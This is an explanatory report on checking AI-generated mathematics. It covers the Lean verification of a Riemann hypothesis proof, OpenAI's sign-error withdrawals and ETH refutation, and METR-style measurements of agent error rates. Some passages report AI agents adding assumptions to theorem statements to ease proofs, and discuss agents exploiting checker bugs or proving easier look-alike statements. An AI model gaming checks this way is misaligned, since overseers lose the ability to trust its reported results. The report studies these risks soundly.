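The condition s ≠ 1 is there because every function in Lean has a value everywhere, even ζ at 1, where it is mathematically undefined. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and as a side effect Mathlib's ζ(1) is a meaningless number, about −0.977. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built the function. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, an anonymous guide to the formal statement, David Loeffler first announced it without this condition, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the meaningless value had been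 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and without the condition the formal statement would have been false even if Riemann was right.

The value isn't 0, so the omission would have done no harm, but an expert had still needed help with one line. Readers can be fairly confident about Mathlib's ζ now, partly because the library contains proofs of well-known facts about it, such as its trivial zeros. Loeffler and Stoll also used the closely related Dirichlet L-functions to prove a classic theorem about primes. A badly wrong definition would probably have made such proofs impossible.

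The release also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, for which it supplies its own formal statements. *The Twenty Lines* shows that a single symbol can make such a statement false. One statement covers zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. It would be false if it also allowed a real part of exactly 0, because some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros there.

Someone also had to confirm that the code proves this statement and not a similar-looking one. Lean lets authors introduce their own notation, so two theorems can look the same on the screen but differ in meaning. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, compared that file with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match. The Lean Language Reference recommends this kind of comparison for any proof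 that might be deliberately misleading, and it includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

### Axioms and missing steps

Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, which took about 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. They could then have Lean list the axioms the theorem uses. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another allows mathematicians to pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets them treat related objects as equal, just as 1 and 13 are the same hour on a clock.

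The list of axioms also reveals unfinished steps. An author who can't yet prove something can write "sorry" in place of the proof, and Lean will continue with a warning. Lean fills the gap with an extra axiom that, according to its manual, can prove anything. If any of the 175,187 files had contained such a gap in an argument the theorem uses, this axiom would have appeared in the list. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found only the three standard axioms in the list.

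Authors sometimes add an axiom on purpose, to stand in for an older result that is too hard to formalize. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute estimated that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

The list of axioms doesn't show every unproved assumption, though. Axiom's agents had made theorems easier to prove by adding assumptions to the theorems themselves, and Lean doesn't count these as axioms. They appear only in the theorem's statement, so the comparison with Mathlib's version was needed to rule them out.

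### Independent checkers

All of this assumes that Lean's kernel works. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding flaws in software, including the kernel (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). In response, Lean's developers have fixed the flaws and encouraged people to check important proofs with several kernels.

So that other programs can check a proof, Lean exports it as a plain data file, with no code that could interfere with the checking. For the Riemann hypothesis the file is 62 gigabytes. Sutherland gave it to nanoda, which had also checked the Fermat proof, and nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. A third program, lean4lean, checked the compiled files and accepted them all after Sutherland raised its step limit,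 which five calculations had hit. Several programs had thus accepted the proof by the evening of its release, whereas the human referees of Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture spent years on it and reached less certainty.

Kernels written by different people probably have different bugs, but they all follow the same logic. If that logic had a flaw, they could all accept the same false proof. Con-leche addresses this problem with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and that proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer.

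Claude helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and also wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked it, so errors in the two could be correlated. This is not a serious worry here, because nanoda and lean4lean are separate projects and Lean's own kernel had checked Claude's proof about con-leche. There is also no sign that AI models have tried to cheat by exploiting bugs in Lean. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

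### The shorter version

Volunteers tried to shrink the code by deleting everything the final theorem didn't use, but they could remove only about 8%, and what was left never compiled. On November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, posted a complete rewrite. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. An ordinary computer can compile the new version in one to two hours.

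Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had already checked the original and repeated the whole process for the compact edition. The compact edition compiled, used the same three axioms and passed checks by six kernels. The text of its five theorems was identical to that in the original.

The two versions use different releases of Mathlib, so identical text could still differ in meaning. *The Twenty Lines* reports that Sutherland compared the underlying definitions and found that some of the lower-level ones had changed. He had not formally checked that the two sets are equivalent. A change in meaning is very unlikely, since Mathlib's developers routinely revise definitions without altering the mathematics, but the kernels would not have detected one.

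The rewrite added little certainty, because several kernels had already accepted the original. It mainly makes the proof easier to check and, eventually, possible to read. By Jay's ratio, 76,000 lines would fill fewer than 1,300 pages. Mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they understood why, and Rubinstein has started a guide for human readers. Its 265-page draft still reduces the hypothesis to 13 assumptions that it does not prove outright.

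### A true theorem about the wrong thing

No kernel can tell whether a definition is the one its author had in mind. A perfect number is one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Whether an odd number can be perfect is a famous question that goes back centuries. Suppose somebody writes the definition in Lean but forgets the word "smaller":

n is perfect if the sum of all the divisors of n equals n.

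They then ask an AI to prove that no odd number greater than 1 is perfect, and it succeeds at once. Both 1 and n divide n, so the sum of its divisors is at least n + 1, which is more than n. The proof is valid, needs no unusual axioms and would pass every kernel. But it doesn't answer the old question, because under this definition no number greater than 1 is perfect, odd or even.

Trying an example is the simplest way to catch this mistake. The divisors of 6 add up to 12, so the definition excludes the best-known perfect number. Authors can guard against such mistakes by proving in Lean that a definition gives the expected results for a few familiar examples.

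A mistake in stating a theorem is easier to notice if it makes the statement false, because nobody can then prove it in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone who made this mistake would waste some effort but publish nothing wrong. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof. Loeffler and Stoll had warned that an AI might prove something that resembles the Riemann hypothesis but is much easier.

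### Papers that claim more than their code

Statement fidelity can also fail when the formal theorem is correct and interesting but weaker than the one in the paper. Xena looked at 290 of OpenAI's AI-written results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees a paper with Lean code attached could easily assume that it does.

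Careful authors also overstate what their checked proofs show. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six proof-checking kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files prove.

The Riemann hypothesis proof could cause similar confusion because many theorems are conditional on the "generalized Riemann hypothesis", a name mathematicians use for more than one statement. Sutherland notes that the release covers only Dirichlet L-functions. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved a conjecture of Emil Artin's about primes by assuming that the hypothesis also holds for functions that come from larger number systems. Alpöge's theorems don't cover those functions, so Hooley's result is still conditional. Someone who went only by the name could wrongly think it had been fully proved.

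### How much people still have to read

A proof checker moves the risk of error from millions of steps to a few definitions and one statement, which people can read. For the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization, *The Twenty Lines* counts 24 lines to read, including the list of axioms. Those lines rely on further definitions in Mathlib, but many people have examined and used those definitions.

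The advantage shrinks when a theorem needs many new definitions, as in two examples from Xena. Mathlib lacks much of what mathematicians need to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and one attempt to state it takes over 10,000 more lines. The statement of Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. The formula for long chains gives a rough idea of the difference if we assume that readers miss a mistake in one line out of every 1,000, or one out of every 10,000, and that these mistakes are independent.

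| What people have to read | Lines | All correct, at 1 mistake in 1,000 | All correct, at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis and its generalization | 24 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 5,600 | 0.4% | 57% |
| Hodge conjecture | 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, because using a definition can expose its mistakes. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups, and calls the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition had left out a real simple group, the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that admits too many groups, because such a definition would make it easier to show that every simple group is on the list.

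AI systems now write definitions faster than people can read them. Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library that contains Axiom's statement, had more than 3 million lines in October 2026, and de Moura has seen proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A wrong definition near the bottom of such a library could affect thousands of later theorems, and people would misunderstand what those theorems say even if every proof were valid.

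## A sign error and a refuted hypothesis in October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model, and the next day it withdrew three of them because of one wrong sign. On October 26 it released a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Computer scientists had relied on that hypothesis since 1999 to argue that many problems have no fast solution, so its refutation removed the support for far more results than the sign error did. The refutation was also easier to deal with, because researchers had named the hypothesis in their theorems.

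### 722 manuscripts in one day

OpenAI had not released the model that wrote the manuscripts. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The papers fall into 372 families of related results, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of the problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

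Other researchers would want to build on many of the claims. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, lists dozens of results in computer science, including faster ways to multiply matrices and whole numbers. It also quotes a warning from OpenAI's repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". By the count on Buzzard's blog Xena, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Somebody had to check the other roughly 400 by reading them, which would take one person almost eight years at a week per paper.

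### One wrong sign

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of them was about the Hodge conjecture. A shape defined by polynomial equations can contain smaller shapes of the same kind, as a surface contains curves, and each smaller shape leaves a trace in the topology of the larger one. The conjecture predicts which traces come from smaller shapes. The manuscript claimed to confirm the prediction for Weil classes on certain shapes with eight complex dimensions. André Weil had suggested looking for counterexamples among Weil classes.

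The argument relied on a theorem that applies only if a certain count is zero. A sign recorded as +1 should have been −1. With the correct sign, the count is not zero, so the theorem doesn't apply and the argument fails.

A simplified example shows how one sign can do this. Mathematicians often count things with signs, so that some cancel others. Suppose four items count as +1, +1, −1 and −1, which add up to 0. If the second item should have been −1, the correct total is −2. Correcting one sign always changes a total like this by 2, so a total that was 0 before the correction can't be 0 after it.

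Two further manuscripts used the same construction, so OpenAI withdrew them too. The three withdrawals out of 722 came from one mistake, not from three separate failures that each had a chance of about 0.4%. The number of papers affected by errors depends on both the per-step error rate and how many papers rely on each faulty step.

金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper. A wrong sign is a definite error, so there was nothing to dispute once OpenAI had identified it. The faulty sentence in Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper took 29 years to find.

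OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts in the same correction and added citations to others. It repaired proofs, corrected statements, replaced an outdated reference, and clarified some assumptions and dependencies, which suggests that a few papers were unclear about what they relied on. Including the withdrawals, 17 manuscripts changed in substance, or 2.4% of the total. This is a minimum for the share with problems, since one day is very little time to check 722 papers.

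None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. To use the theorem in Lean, the model would have had to prove that the count is zero. With the correct sign there is no such proof, so the argument would have stopped there, and the other two papers would have relied on an unproved assumption. A wrong sign in a definition could still have gone undetected, because Lean doesn't check statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement matches the intended one.

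The claim about Weil classes may still be true despite the withdrawal. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company corrects errors where it can and withdraws papers it cannot repair. So OpenAI had no repair ready on October 7, but somebody may still find one, as Papakyriakopoulos did for Dehn's lemma.

The mistake did little damage because it came to light before anyone outside OpenAI had much time to use the three papers. Human mathematicians can't build much on a paper in a day, but the agents in the Fermat project proved about 2,700 theorems a day. If agents elsewhere had started building on the new manuscripts at once, they could have produced a lot of work in that time that somebody would have had to trace and discard. OpenAI keeps every earlier version of its papers public, which preserves the record, but a reader who finds an old version might not notice the correction.

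Some mathematicians doubted that OpenAI had checked the papers properly before releasing them. Constantin mentions one who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, which the same model had solved in September. A group of professional mathematicians objected that nobody in the field had asked for this work, and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. If many do, fewer experts will read the roughly 400 papers that have no Lean proof.

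### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis says

The hypothesis is about a type of puzzle called 3-SAT. Each variable in the puzzle can be true or false, and each condition is a choice of three options, at least one of which has to hold. For example:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

Setting a to true and the other three to false satisfies all three conditions. With n variables there are 2^n possible assignments, so trying all of them for 100 variables takes about 10^30 attempts. Many other problems, from scheduling to circuit design, can be rewritten as 3-SAT, so a fast method for it would be very useful.

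Researchers found methods that beat trying everything, but the time they took still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, building on work with Francis Zane, proposed that this is unavoidable. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Fortnow, gives the definition:

There is a number c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn).

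This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. A strong version, SETH, covers k-SAT, in which each condition has k options instead of three:

For every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1 − ε)n).

In other words, as the conditions get longer, the best method gets closer to trying everything. SETH implies ETH, so a refutation of ETH also refutes SETH.

The evidence for the hypotheses was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods. Beame (2024) explained in the course notes *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* that after more than 50 years the best algorithms barely improved on brute force, and called it reasonable to assume that this reflects the true difficulty of the problems. That assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, which rules out only methods whose running time grows like a fixed power of n.

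### How other results came to depend on it

To show that a problem is hard, researchers proved that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for SAT. If SAT has no fast method, neither does the other problem. Ryan Williams used this strategy to connect SETH with the orthogonal vectors problem:

1. Split the n variables into two halves. Each half has 2^(n/2) possible assignments. Call this number N.
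2. For each assignment of a half, write down a list of numbers, called a vector, with one entry per condition. The entry is 0 if the assignment already satisfies the condition and 1 if it doesn't.
3. Take one vector from each half, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. If the total is 0, the vectors are orthogonal, and every condition holds thanks to one half or the other.
4. A solution to the puzzle is therefore the same thing as an orthogonal pair.

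In the example above, let a and b be one half and c and d the other. Setting a to true and b to false gives (0, 1, 0), because it leaves only the second condition unsatisfied. Setting c and d to false gives (1, 0, 0). The total is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 0, so the two assignments together solve the puzzle. If c is true and d is false, the second vector is (0, 1, 0) and the total is 1, because neither half satisfies the second condition.

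Comparing every vector in one half with every vector in the other takes about N² steps, which is 2^n, the same as trying every assignment. Now suppose somebody found a method that needs only N^(2 − ε) steps. Since N is 2^(n/2), that method would solve the puzzle in time

2^((1 − ε/2)n)

for every k, and SETH says this is impossible. So if SETH holds, no method for orthogonal vectors is much faster than comparing every pair.

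Other results can then use this one. Suppose the task is to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart. For two vectors u and v, the squared distance between them is

|u|² + |v|² − 2(u · v)

where |u| is the length of u and u · v is the total from step 3. Extra entries can make all the vectors equally long and keep pairs from the same half close together. The furthest pair is then the one with the smallest u · v, which is an orthogonal pair if there is one. In this way, a much faster method for furthest pairs would also give one for orthogonal vectors and for SAT.

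This simple version needs many dimensions. In 2026 Saha, Xu and Ye published "Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH". As the title indicates, their proof needs only that the number of dimensions grow with the number of points, however slowly. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists their paper among the research that followed an AI-generated disproof, in May, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points at distance 1 from each other.

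ETH had similar consequences for cliques, which are groups of people in a network who all know each other.

| Problem | Obvious method | What the hypothesis implied |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest clique among n people | try every group, about 2^n steps | under ETH, the time grows exponentially with n |
| Find a clique of k people among n | try every group of k, about n^k steps | under ETH, the exponent must grow in proportion to k |
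| Find an orthogonal pair among n vectors | compare every pair, about n² steps | under SETH, no method takes n^(2 − ε) steps |
| Find the furthest pair among n points | compare every pair, about n² steps | under SETH, no method takes n^(2 − ε) steps |

### The refutation

OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a k-SAT puzzle has a solution, for any fixed k, and even counts the solutions. Leaving out a smaller factor, it takes time

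2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

where the O allows for a constant multiple. ETH requires the exponent to be at least a fixed share of n. Here the share shrinks toward zero as n grows, though very slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the share looks like this:

| Number of variables | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (about 65,000) | 1 |
| 2^256 (a number with 78 digits) | 1/2 |
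| 2^65,536 (a number with 19,729 digits) | 1/16 |

The real algorithm needs even larger puzzles to show an advantage. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions). No computer could store such a puzzle. The refutation doesn't help anyone solve real puzzles faster, but it disproves ETH because ETH concerns how solving time grows for arbitrarily large n.

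OpenAI also published a Lean proof. Szeider checked its formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. The difference doesn't matter here, because any bound whose ratio to n shrinks to zero refutes ETH.

Anthropic released its own refutation, which an internal Claude model had found and which also has a Lean proof. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an algorithm that also counts the solutions. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof within days, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. People could therefore read a short argument for this result much sooner than for the Riemann hypothesis.

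OpenAI handled this release differently from the one on October 6. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organize groups to study them. For the ETH proof, OpenAI turned to Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, and Williams, much of whose work depended on it.

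### What the refutation left standing

The theorems that assumed ETH or SETH are still true as stated. For example, Williams correctly proved that if SETH holds, orthogonal vectors need quadratic time. But SETH is false, so this result no longer shows how hard the problem is.

Fortnow stresses that the failure of the hypotheses doesn't make their consequences false. Williams showed how to turn a SAT puzzle into an orthogonal vectors problem, so a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast one for SAT. He did not show how to turn every orthogonal vectors problem into a small SAT puzzle, so the new SAT algorithm doesn't automatically give a faster one for orthogonal vectors.

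The refutation also gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. P versus NP is still open. Similar savings for every problem in NP would require a far faster SAT algorithm than OpenAI's.

Many people will probably still believe that the orthogonal vectors problem needs quadratic time, since nobody has found a much faster method. But Beame's notes gave the same kind of evidence for the hypotheses in 2024, and it turned out to be misleading.

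Researchers can recover some of the lost results by changing the assumption. The argument from orthogonal vectors to furthest pairs in many dimensions does not involve SAT, so an author can drop SETH and write "if orthogonal vectors need quadratic time, so do furthest pairs". The new assumption is weaker than SETH but still a conjecture.

### What it helps to name an assumption

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow could already list examples of results that had lost their support. Anyone can find more by searching papers for "ETH" or "SETH", which is much easier than working out which papers rely on a particular lemma. Saha, Xu and Ye named their assumption in the title, so a reader who had heard the news could see the problem without opening the paper. Fortnow jokes that a new book on these hardness results, by his co-blogger Bill Gasarch with Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi,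 was "badly timed", but the book needs no retractions.

A named assumption is also useful if it turns out to be true. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers and proved that it always gives the right answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. When Alpöge and Claude proved that hypothesis in November 2026, Miller's result became unconditional without any change to his proof.

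But naming an assumption doesn't reduce the number of results that lose their support if it is false. Suppose 1,000 results all assume the same hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, all 1,000 lose their support together. If each result instead had its own assumption with the same chance of being false, about 100 would lose their support, and it would almost never happen to all 1,000. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a shared hypothesis concentrates it in one event, as happened to this part of computer science in October.

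People who use a conditional result also have to keep the label that marks it as conditional. Complexity theorists were careful to write "under SETH", but most people who used the classification of finite simple groups before its quasithin case was finished did not say that their results were conditional.

The biggest limitation is that authors can name only the assumptions they know they are making. SETH was a famous open question, so everyone who used it knew it might be false. Nobody would write "if this sign is +1, then ..." in a paper, because a sign looks like something the author has already worked out. OpenAI's general warning about unformalized results covered the three withdrawn papers, but it applied equally to about 400 manuscripts and gave no reason to suspect these three in particular.

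## Long tasks with known answers: does the error rate stay constant?

The mathematical cases show how one mistake can affect later work, but not how often an AI model makes mistakes or whether it makes them more often as the work goes on. To measure both, researchers give models long tasks with known answers.

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the formula (1 − e)^n, treating each word as a step, to argue that language models were bound to fail at long answers. Nouha Dziri and colleagues made a related argument the same year, after finding that models' accuracy at multiplication collapsed as the numbers got longer. Since then the length of tasks that models can finish has grown exponentially, partly because newer models make fewer errors per step and partly because they can sometimes notice and correct mistakes.

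### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays experts to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

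In METR's first results, from March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons were doubling every seven months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time has fallen to roughly 3.6 months. The trend is clearest for tasks that a program can grade. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

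Estimates of any one model's horizon are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were hard enough at the time. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

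### A half-life for AI agents

METR's curve describes how success falls with length, but it doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element, and the 50% horizon, T, is its half-life:

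chance of success on a task of length t = (1/2)^(t/T)

This is the simple model from the start of the report, with each minute as a step. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a half-life of 59 minutes means an error rate of about 1.2% per minute.

Ord's model also predicts how much shorter a task must be if the agent has to be more reliable. The horizon for a success rate p, divided by the horizon for a success rate q, is

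ln(p) / ln(q)

If the error rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, which gives 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given how noisy the data were. The predicted 99% horizon is only 51 seconds.

A constant error rate would explain why an agent that can do one day's work often fails at two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two. Ord took the good fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part means failing the task, and that the agents of 2025 were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

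The people METR tested did better on long tasks than a constant error rate predicts. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so only 6% should have succeeded at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. They may have been better at fixing their own mistakes. The result could also be a statistical effect of averaging strong and weak performers, which also mattered for AI agents.

### Does the rate fall during a task?

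In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes a new analysis of METR's data that adds one number, k, to the formula:

chance of success = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the error rate is constant, as in the old model. The rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The best fit for every AI model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and for humans it was 0.37. The table shows how much the value of k matters for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

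| Length of task | k = 1 (constant rate) | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

A curve like this can appear even if the error rate never falls during any task. If the rate did fall, that would be good news for long chains of research, because an agent that got through the first few hours would be fairly unlikely to fail later.

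Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its chance of getting through each hour without failing is constant, at 90% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. Its average success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks, 41% on two-hour tasks (the average of 81% and 1%), and about 37% on three-hour tasks. From the averages alone, its failure rate seems to fall from 50% in the first hour to about 11% in the third. It seems to fall because the agent fails almost all of the long hard tasks, so nearly all its successes on long tasks are on easy ones, where the failure rate was low from the start.

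*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem affects the whole method. METR can't use a curve of this type to rule out an error rate that rises within every task, however accurately it measures the curve. Ord had mentioned the possibility in a 2025 footnote.

METR's tasks do vary a lot in this way. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin flip, it would have succeeded six times in a row on less than 2% of tasks.

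Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for models is nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

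Zhao tried to get around the problem with repeated attempts at the same task. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed is 41%, exactly the same as for one attempt at a two-hour task. A constant rate implies this equality, because two separate hours then carry the same risk as two hours in a row. If the rate fell during a task, the second hour would be safer than the first, so a single two-hour attempt would be more likely to succeed than both one-hour attempts, and if the rate rose, it would be less likely to.

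When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed a clearly falling error rate. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results pointed to a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only attempts launched at different times. This restriction matters because attempts launched together can fail for the same reason, such as a server fault. The evidence was weaker in METR's newer data. Three of the five strong models that allowed the comparison of attempts launched at different times still showed a rising rate, but none of ten models did when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed.

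Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. The agent's errors may accumulate as it works, or long tasks may be harder per minute than short ones. Zhao points out that METR never observes the same task at two different lengths, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Marking every step

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran an experiment that avoids this difficulty because every step is equally hard. To find out whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes carrying out a plan, the researchers supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge. The model gets a list of words with a number for each. In every turn it receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The researchers know the right total after every turn.

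Models still got worse as the task went on, partly because long inputs are harder for models in general. The team altered the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals, and found that models made more mistakes when the record contained more of their own mistakes. They called this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the way it has been going, so after a record full of errors, another error may be the natural continuation.

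Self-conditioning means that a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. For example, its error rate might start at 1% and rise by 0.2 percentage points with each mistake in its record. Errors are then no longer independent, but the chance of a perfect run stays the same because the effect starts only after the first mistake. Self-conditioning matters in work that can still succeed after a few mistakes.

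| Steps | Average number of mistakes at a constant 1% | With self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 |

The effect is almost invisible over 100 steps, so a short test would miss it. By step 1,000, the model's error rate has risen from 1% to more than 7%, and it has made three times as many mistakes as it would have at a constant 1%.

Larger models could carry out longer tasks, but size alone did not reduce self-conditioning. Letting a model reason before answering did reduce it, and also let the model complete many more steps in one turn. Most leading models now reason by default, so the problem is probably smaller for them than for models that answered directly. The experiment doesn't show whether they avoid it in research, where a wrong result from an earlier step is harder to recognize than a wrong sum.

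The "illusion" in the title is that progress can look trivial on a short test. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps it can take before it has an even chance of having made a mistake, from 69 to 138. At 99.9% the number is 693. LeCun's formula therefore also implies that small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks possible.

### A million steps without a mistake

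A model that is 99.9% accurate per step has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed over a million steps without one. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

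MAKER assigned each move to a separate agent and gave it the current position and the strategy but not the history of earlier moves, which removed most of the opportunity for self-conditioning. The system collected several answers for each move and chose one by vote.

In the strongest version of the vote, the system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead. Suppose each vote is right with probability 1 − e, and there is only one wrong answer, which gets the rest. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins and swap every vote. The wrong answer now wins, and the new sequence has k fewer right votes and k more wrong ones. It is therefore less likely than the original by a factor of ((1 − e)/e)^k. The same is true of every such pair of sequences, so the odds that the right answer wins are

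((1 − e)/e)^k to 1

With an error rate of 1% and a lead of three votes, the odds are 99 × 99 × 99, or about 970,000 to 1. The following table applies this to the whole puzzle.

| Lead needed | Errors per step | Chance of a perfect million-step run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10^4577 |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 10^46 |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

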